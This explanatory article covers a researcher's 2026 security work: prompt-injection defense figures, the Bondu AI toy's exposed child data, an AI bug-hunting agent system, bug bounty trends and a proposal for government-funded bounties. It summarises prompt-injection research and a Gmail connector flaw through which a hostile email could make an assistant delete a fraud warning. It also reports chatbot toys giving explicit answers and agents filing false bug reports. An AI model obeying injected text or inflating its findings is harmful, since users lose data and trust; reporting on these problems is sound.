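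*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that, by OpenAI's own figures, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks but only 97.13% of those hidden in outside content. OpenAI also offers a Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT that restricts outgoing connections, though it says injected text can still affect ChatGPT's answers in this mode. Like Thacker's fixes, Lockdown Mode blocks ways for data to leave, on the assumption that hostile text will get in.

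Research published in 2026 suggests why training alone has not solved the problem. In a paper Willison discussed in June, Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that models judge who is speaking partly by the style of the text. When they rewrote hostile text so that it no longer resembled a model's own reasoning or other privileged text, the success rate of their attacks fell from 61% to 10%. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times*, reported that training agents on more attacks had left them easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may contain the same attack many times. Ariel Fogel of OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a London conference in June (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

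### The Bondu toy

In January 2026 a neighbour asked Thacker to check two AI toys she had ordered for her children. The toys, made by Bondu, use a language model to talk with children. Thacker (2026) says in *Hacking An AI Children's Toy* that his first impression was good. The company had a safety page and advertised two certifications. He asked his friend Joel, the hacker Teknogeek, to help examine the systems behind the toy's mobile app.

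About half an hour into his search, Joel noticed the address of a Bondu website in the security settings that the company's server sends to browsers. The site was the company's administration panel, although he assumed it was for parents. Its "Login with Google" button let in anyone with a Google account.

The panel contained transcripts of every conversation children had had with the toy, along with the children's names, birth dates, likes and dislikes, relatives' names, and the goals parents had set. The OECD's *AI Toy Company Exposes 50,000 Children's Chat Logs Due to Security Flaw* (2026) puts the number of chat logs at over 50,000. The panel could also restart the toys and update their software. Separately, the two men found an IDOR that let them retrieve a child's profile by guessing its ID.

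Bondu had failed to check who was logging in and what they were allowed to see, as any web company might. Neither flaw involved prompt injection. But the AI made the failure more serious, because Bondu had to store each child's profile and past conversations so that the toy could personalize its answers.

Thacker's timeline gives the year as 2025, which must be a mistake for 2026. The toy used GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Thacker also says that he and Joel contacted the company over a weekend, and the date they did so, 10 January, was a Saturday in 2026 but a Friday in 2025. Axios' *Senator presses AI toy company on child data privacy* (2026), published on 3 February, says that researchers had reported the exposure the month before.

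Joel emailed Bondu's support team at 4:43 pm and found the chief executive on LinkedIn an hour later. He sent the full report at 6:44 pm, and Bondu took the panel offline ten minutes later. By the next day the company had fixed both flaws and others that it found while checking for similar mistakes. Bondu told the hunters that its logs showed no unauthorised access except theirs, and it began setting up a bug bounty program.

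Thacker praised this response and some of the toy's design. Bondu deleted audio recordings after a set period, and he saw no way to listen through a toy's microphone. This is only partly reassuring because he does not say whether an intruder could have used the panel to install altered software on the toys.

Senator Maggie Hassan was less satisfied. She wrote to Bondu to ask how the exposure had happened, who could see the data, and whether the company had used AI tools to build the faulty systems. She pointed out that Bondu marketed the toy for children aged three to nine.

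Thacker wrote that he would have been inclined to buy the toy for his own children before the finding, which changed his mind about smart toys and even smart devices in general. One reason was that he had found flaws in nearly everything in his years of bounty hunting. Another was that a company's staff can see what a device collects even if outsiders can't, as at Bondu, where the whole team had access because everyone helped with customer support.

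He also doubted that children should have a toy that gives them access to so much internet content. Later tests of other toys are relevant to that question, though the Bondu flaws are not. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys for its 2026 report. Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told the testers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

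On 30 June 2026 Thacker launched AI Safety For Parents, a ten-day email course. He said social media had harmed children in ways their parents did not foresee, and that he wanted to prevent AI from doing the same. He did not want to keep AI away from children altogether. In July he launched a learning app for young children with an AI coach that explains lessons and gives hints but not answers. He contrasted it with "an unsupervised chatbot pretending to be a child's best friend".

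## What happened when he gave the hacking to AI agents?

In the first half of 2026, Thacker and his hacking partner JD ran a system of AI agents that searched companies' websites for flaws. They counted 126 findings. Thacker had been predicting something like this for about two years.

### Early forecasts

Thacker's favourite word for an AI agent that looks for security flaws with little human direction is "hackbot". In 2024 he gave a ten-minute TEDx talk, "The Rise of Hackbots", at the University of Kentucky. He announced it in a newsletter, *New AI Security Papers and my TEDx talk on Hackbots*, where he also wrote that AI agents would eventually outhack humans, though he did not say when.

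He gave more specific estimates in 2025 in *This is How They Tell Me Bug Bounty Ends*. He thought hackbots could find maybe 1% of the flaws in a well-defended live application, mostly simple ones that are easy to verify. He expected a "slow handoff" to machines, and thought that for some time one good hacker working with a hackbot would find more bugs than almost anyone else. He predicted that by the end of the year such a pair would earn more in bounties than it spent on AI. He also thought the first team to do this well would report more than 500 real bugs that year.

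By his own account, the first prediction came true just in time, in December 2025, when any skilled hacker could spend hundreds of dollars on AI and earn thousands. That date may be a little early, since he and JD both credit Anthropic's Claude 4.6 models, which came out in February 2026.

The figure of 500 has less support. BetaNews' *The rise of the 'bionic hacker'* says that all autonomous agents together sent HackerOne over 560 valid reports. XBOW's agent had reported 285 flaws when it topped HackerOne's US leaderboard, according to NYU's *An AI-driven pen tester became a top bug hunter on HackerOne*.

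His view that people would stay ahead for a while has held up better. *Be skeptical of milestone announcements by young AI startups* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, noted that mostly the same freelancers topped the leaderboards in early 2026 as before XBOW's success. But a leaderboard doesn't show how much of a freelancer's work an AI did, so the rankings fit his idea of hackers and hackbots working together.

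### Building the hackbot

JD describes the system he and Thacker built in Thacker's *The Bug Bounty Singularity* (2026). Both men had already written sets of instructions, called skills, for Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. Thacker's were for searching widely, and JD's were for closely reading the code that a website sends to the browser. They combined the skills on rented servers and gave the system a list of bounty programs. It would search widely and then study every target in depth, which no person has time to do.

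They had it running within three hours. Eight hours later it had used a quarter of their AI budget and filled a dashboard with worthless reports, including a "critical" flaw that was nonsense. The same skills had worked on their own computers, where the two men had been steering the agent, noticing when it was wasting time and telling it to retry a request or look elsewhere.

They had the system log every command, request and conclusion to a chat channel so they could see where it went wrong. The logs showed that the worker, the agent that does the hacking, stopped too early. It would spend twenty minutes on a target, accept the first plausible explanation for anything odd, and write a polished report. They put the worker in a loop that turned each result into new tasks, and it then worked for hours, even on targets with almost nothing to find.

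To fix this, they added an orchestrator, a second agent that watches the worker and judges whether the target deserves more time. It ends the search if the target looks poor, or urges the worker on if the target looks promising, with messages such as "there is definitely a bug here. find it!"

The orchestrator cannot verify that, and telling a language model that a bug exists seems likely to make it report one that isn't there. When the two men measured false findings, they made up roughly 80% of the total. Thacker's solution was a validator, an agent whose only job is to disprove what the worker reports. If the worker reports that a page will run an attacker's code, the validator looks for reasons why it would not.

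The share of false findings fell to about 60%, which means there were about 1.5 false findings for each real one, down from four.

Brendan Dolan-Gavitt, who leads XBOW's work on its agent, would not use a language model for this step. XBOW checks findings with ordinary programs, which give the same answer every time. A program can load a page and check whether the injected code runs. Programs that check for access-control flaws are harder to write, because the program needs a rule for who is supposed to see each record. Many of the hackbot's findings were access-control flaws.

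JD thought the biggest improvement in quality came from letting the agents work from logged-in accounts, where most of the valuable flaws are. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, liked that the story did not depend on models getting smarter, and stressed how long such systems can keep looking for flaws. But JD wrote that Claude 4.6 "changed everything", because until then agents had only sped up the two men's own work.

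### The 126 findings

The two men rated 49 of the findings critical, 39 high, 31 medium and 3 low, and left 4 unrated, so 88 (70%) were rated high or critical. *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis* (Rice, 2026) puts the share across HackerOne at 32% of validated findings in early 2026. The comparison is rough because companies had not yet checked some of the hackbot's findings.

Companies had accepted, triaged or were still reviewing 77 of the reports. They had closed 35 as duplicates and 14 as harmless or not applicable. The two men add the first two groups together and call the result "confirmed real":

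(77 + 35) / 126 = 112 / 126 ≈ 89%

Counting duplicates as real flaws is reasonable, but counting reports still in review is not, because nobody has confirmed them. The post does not say how many of the 77 were still in review, but it marks at least two critical findings as "New". If companies later rejected 20 of the 77, the rate would fall to 92 out of 126, or 73%.

The 60% false-positive rate applies to what the agents produced, while the 89% applies only to the reports the two men sent in. At a 60% false rate, 112 real findings would come with 168 false ones. Only 14 rejected reports went to companies, so about 154 false findings must have been thrown out first, presumably by Thacker and JD. The post leaves out this work when it describes a system that "two guys point at a target and walk away from".

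The total itself may be slightly high. It covers everything described in the post, and that includes three findings by another company's agent.

The 126 findings over five months average about six a week between two people. Thacker's claimed lifetime total implies four or five a week by himself, so the hackbot did not obviously increase the number of reports. It more likely helped by finding more serious flaws and saving hours of searching.

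The largest reward was $15,000. That and the 11 smaller rewards listed in the post add up to about $53,000. Some high-severity and critical findings were still unpaid. The two men do not give their total earnings or what they spent on AI, so their profit is unknown.

One of the itemised rewards was $7,500 from Google for a flaw in its Gmail connector, which lets AI agents use a person's mailbox. An agent with permission only to read and compose messages could also move conversations to the trash, mark them as spam or remove them from the inbox. Gmail itself rejected these changes when the same credentials were used with it directly, so the connector was missing the check. The reward was $5,000 plus a 50% bonus from a Google hacking event.

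The flaw also weakened a defence against prompt injection. If a user let an assistant read mail but not delete it, a hostile email could still make the assistant throw away a fraud warning from the user's bank.

### Does it still take a skilled hacker?

Another hunter, Xclow3n, spent a week testing four ways to find flaws with AI. One target yielded 14 confirmed flaws in 20 minutes, but one approach found nothing useful, and most of the findings "fell apart" during exploitation, according to YesWeHack's *'AI a force multiplier not a replacement'*.

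Thacker's own numbers are similar, since most of the hackbot's findings were false even after the validator had checked them. He replied in a March 2026 post that an experienced hunter can cope with this. By then Claude Code had been his main hacking tool for a couple of months, and he had found 15 flaws in six weeks with a setup that connected it to Caido. He wrote that the agent often reports a critical bug that isn't one, and that he can dismiss it quickly because he has seen so many bugs and non-bugs. Experience also helps a hunter choose where to point the agent. "Grandma can't do it", he concluded, though he thought beginners could make money for the next couple of months because AI subscriptions were so cheap.

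He expected people to stay involved for at least a couple of years. The Caido add-on he helped build puts an agent's requests in the tool hunters already use to inspect web traffic, so the hunters can repeat and check those requests. He advises Caido, but the add-on is open source.

HackerOne's chief executive, Kara Sprague, took much the same view in an interview by Zorz (2026), *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO*. She said AI is good at finding familiar bugs in bulk but less reliable when a flaw depends on how a business works, such as a refund process that someone can abuse. Her company depends on human hunters, which gives her a reason to favor them, but she would not predict how long their advantage would last.

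In August 2026 Thacker used the AI model GPT-5.6 Daybreak Blue to look for bugs in the dungeon game NetHack. His friend Demo, a bug bounty hunter, liked to break the game each year with bugs he had found in it. Thacker wanted to do the same, but he says he is not nearly as good as Demo at finding deep flaws in source code. Within a few hours, the model found a way to crash the game at any moment.

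Thacker (2026) explains in *Using Genius AI Models for Important Things* that a well-timed crash left an item in two places when the game recovered. He used this on a public server to copy wands that grant wishes. Other players noticed how many wishes were being made and alerted the developers, who fixed the flaw. By then he had enough magic to summon and kill large numbers of krakens, and he reached the top of the server's NetHack 5.0 leaderboard with 29,926,212 points. The developers credited him with the report and let the score stand.

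The model supplied technical skill that Thacker lacked, which slightly weakens his argument about grandmothers. But he chose the target and knew what sort of bug he wanted, partly because Demo had told him what to look for. The post was still the newest on his website on 11 November, although he also publishes on X and through the podcast.

### Did bug reports double?

On 24 February 2026 Thacker predicted that hunters would submit twice as many bugs that year as in 2025. He expected the number to dwindle in the year or two after that, because companies would run hackbots on their own systems and leave less for outsiders to find.

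Submissions have nearly doubled. HackerOne received 46,947 in March, 76% more than a year earlier, according to co-founder Rice. Around June, HackerOne put the yearly growth at 92%. The third quarter was its busiest on record, and the company said in *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) that it expected volume to keep climbing. Some programs have grown much faster. The software company Elastic says in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that it received over 1,390 reports in the first half of the year, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

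If Thacker meant real flaws, the growth looks much smaller. HackerOne (2026) counted 92,194 valid reports between July 2025 and June 2026, only 9% more than the roughly 84,900 its *9th Edition Hacker-Powered Security Report 2025/2026* (2025) gives for the previous twelve months. That may understate the growth in 2026, because half of the later period fell before then and triagers may not have finished with the newest reports. But Rice says that about 25% of submissions were valid throughout, which would mean some 11,700 valid reports in March alone, compared with an average of about 7,700 a month for the year. Either March was exceptional or HackerOne counts valid reports in more than one way.

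Opinions differ on whether AI has made reports worse. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used file-transfer tool curl, told Michigan Public (2026) that almost all the bad reports had gone. He estimated that about one in ten reports described a security flaw and that most of the others described real bugs. Intigriti, another bounty platform, also says reports have surged without a fall in quality. But Hale (2026) writes in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its program into public and private schemes in July because of the flood.

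Hunters are earning more in total but less for each report. Sprague told Zorz that HackerOne's payouts rose 26% in the first half of 2026. If submissions rose by 76% to 92%, the average submission earned roughly 30% less than a year before. She expects payouts for routine findings to fall further.

The decline Thacker forecast has not begun, but companies are doing more of their own searching for flaws, as he expected. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to powerful models for defence, had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). That is more than the number of valid reports HackerOne received in a year, though a flaw in source code is not quite the same as a bounty report.

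### Operation Floodlight

On 1 July 2026, Thacker published both the hackbot's results and his proposal for government-funded bounties on critical infrastructure. Without a bounty program, a hunter who finds a serious flaw in a hospital's systems may have no clear way to report it and may be in legal danger for having looked.

In *Operation Floodlight* (Thacker, 2026), he proposed paying the rewards from a grant fund so that the hospital would not have to pay them. He suggested starting with a few sectors, such as healthcare, water and emergency services. A central office, probably run through the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), would check each report, find the system's owner and track the repair. Hunters would have legal protection if they followed the rules, which would ban destructive tests, phishing, and anything that could affect patient care or public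 safety.

Thacker did not much mind whether the first budget was $25 million or $500 million. At his top rate of $5,000 each, even $25 million would pay for 5,000 critical flaws, not counting staff costs. He listed repair grants as optional.

He based the idea on *Operation Patchlight* (IFP, 2025), a plan by Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher. It asks for $2.4 billion over three years. $1.4 billion would pay to find and fix flaws in open-source code, which hospitals, banks and power grids use, and $1 billion would fund AI tools for the people who defend infrastructure. The plan also asks AI companies to give defenders early, cheap access to new models. Thacker liked it but wanted something "more offensive in nature".

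That difference creates most of Floodlight's legal difficulty. Anyone may examine open-source code, but Floodlight would send strangers to test live systems whose owners never agreed to it. Thacker called legal protection "the hard part". Under the main US anti-hacking law, owners can sue and prosecutors can bring charges, so a promise from a federal agency would not be enough. Congress would probably have to change the law. Thacker's precedent is a Defense Department program that passes flaw reports to military contractors, but those contractors choose to join, so it is a precedent only for routing the reports.

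The safety rules would also be hard to follow. A hunter outside a hospital's network often can't tell whether a server supports patient care, and old equipment can crash under an ordinary scan. A hackbot that runs for hours would add to the risk. Thacker wrote the proposal because of AI agents, but his rules do not mention them.

Fixing flaws may be a bigger problem than the law. Rice reports that HackerOne's customers fixed about 19% more flaws than a year earlier, while submissions grew by 76%. HackerOne's count of valid but unfixed reports rose 131% between 2024 and 2026. Infrastructure operators are even slower, and IFP says hospitals take 491 days on average to apply critical updates to their equipment. In *AI Sped Discovery, Not Delivery*, Agarwal describes two cases that CISA coordinated in 2026. The programmers began fixing the flaws within a day, but the public advisories came seven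 and eleven weeks later. *Cybersecurity's Bottleneck*, an opinion article on a manufacturing website, argues that more findings give an operator who cannot patch only a longer list of existing flaws.

This objection is strong for medical devices and factory equipment but weaker for websites. An owner can take a leaking web portal offline the same day, as Bondu did, and several of Thacker's examples are portals or accounts. A first version limited to such systems would also avoid much of the danger to patients. For anything harder to repair, the grants he called optional would have to come first.

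Thacker wanted Floodlight running before open-source models became good at finding flaws. He may already be too late. Cybersecurity Dive reports that free AI systems from a US government contest are finding flaws at far lower cost than the leading companies' models. In the newsletter where he proposed Floodlight, he asked readers with influence over government grants or large-scale philanthropy to contact him. It is unclear whether anyone has offered to fund it.
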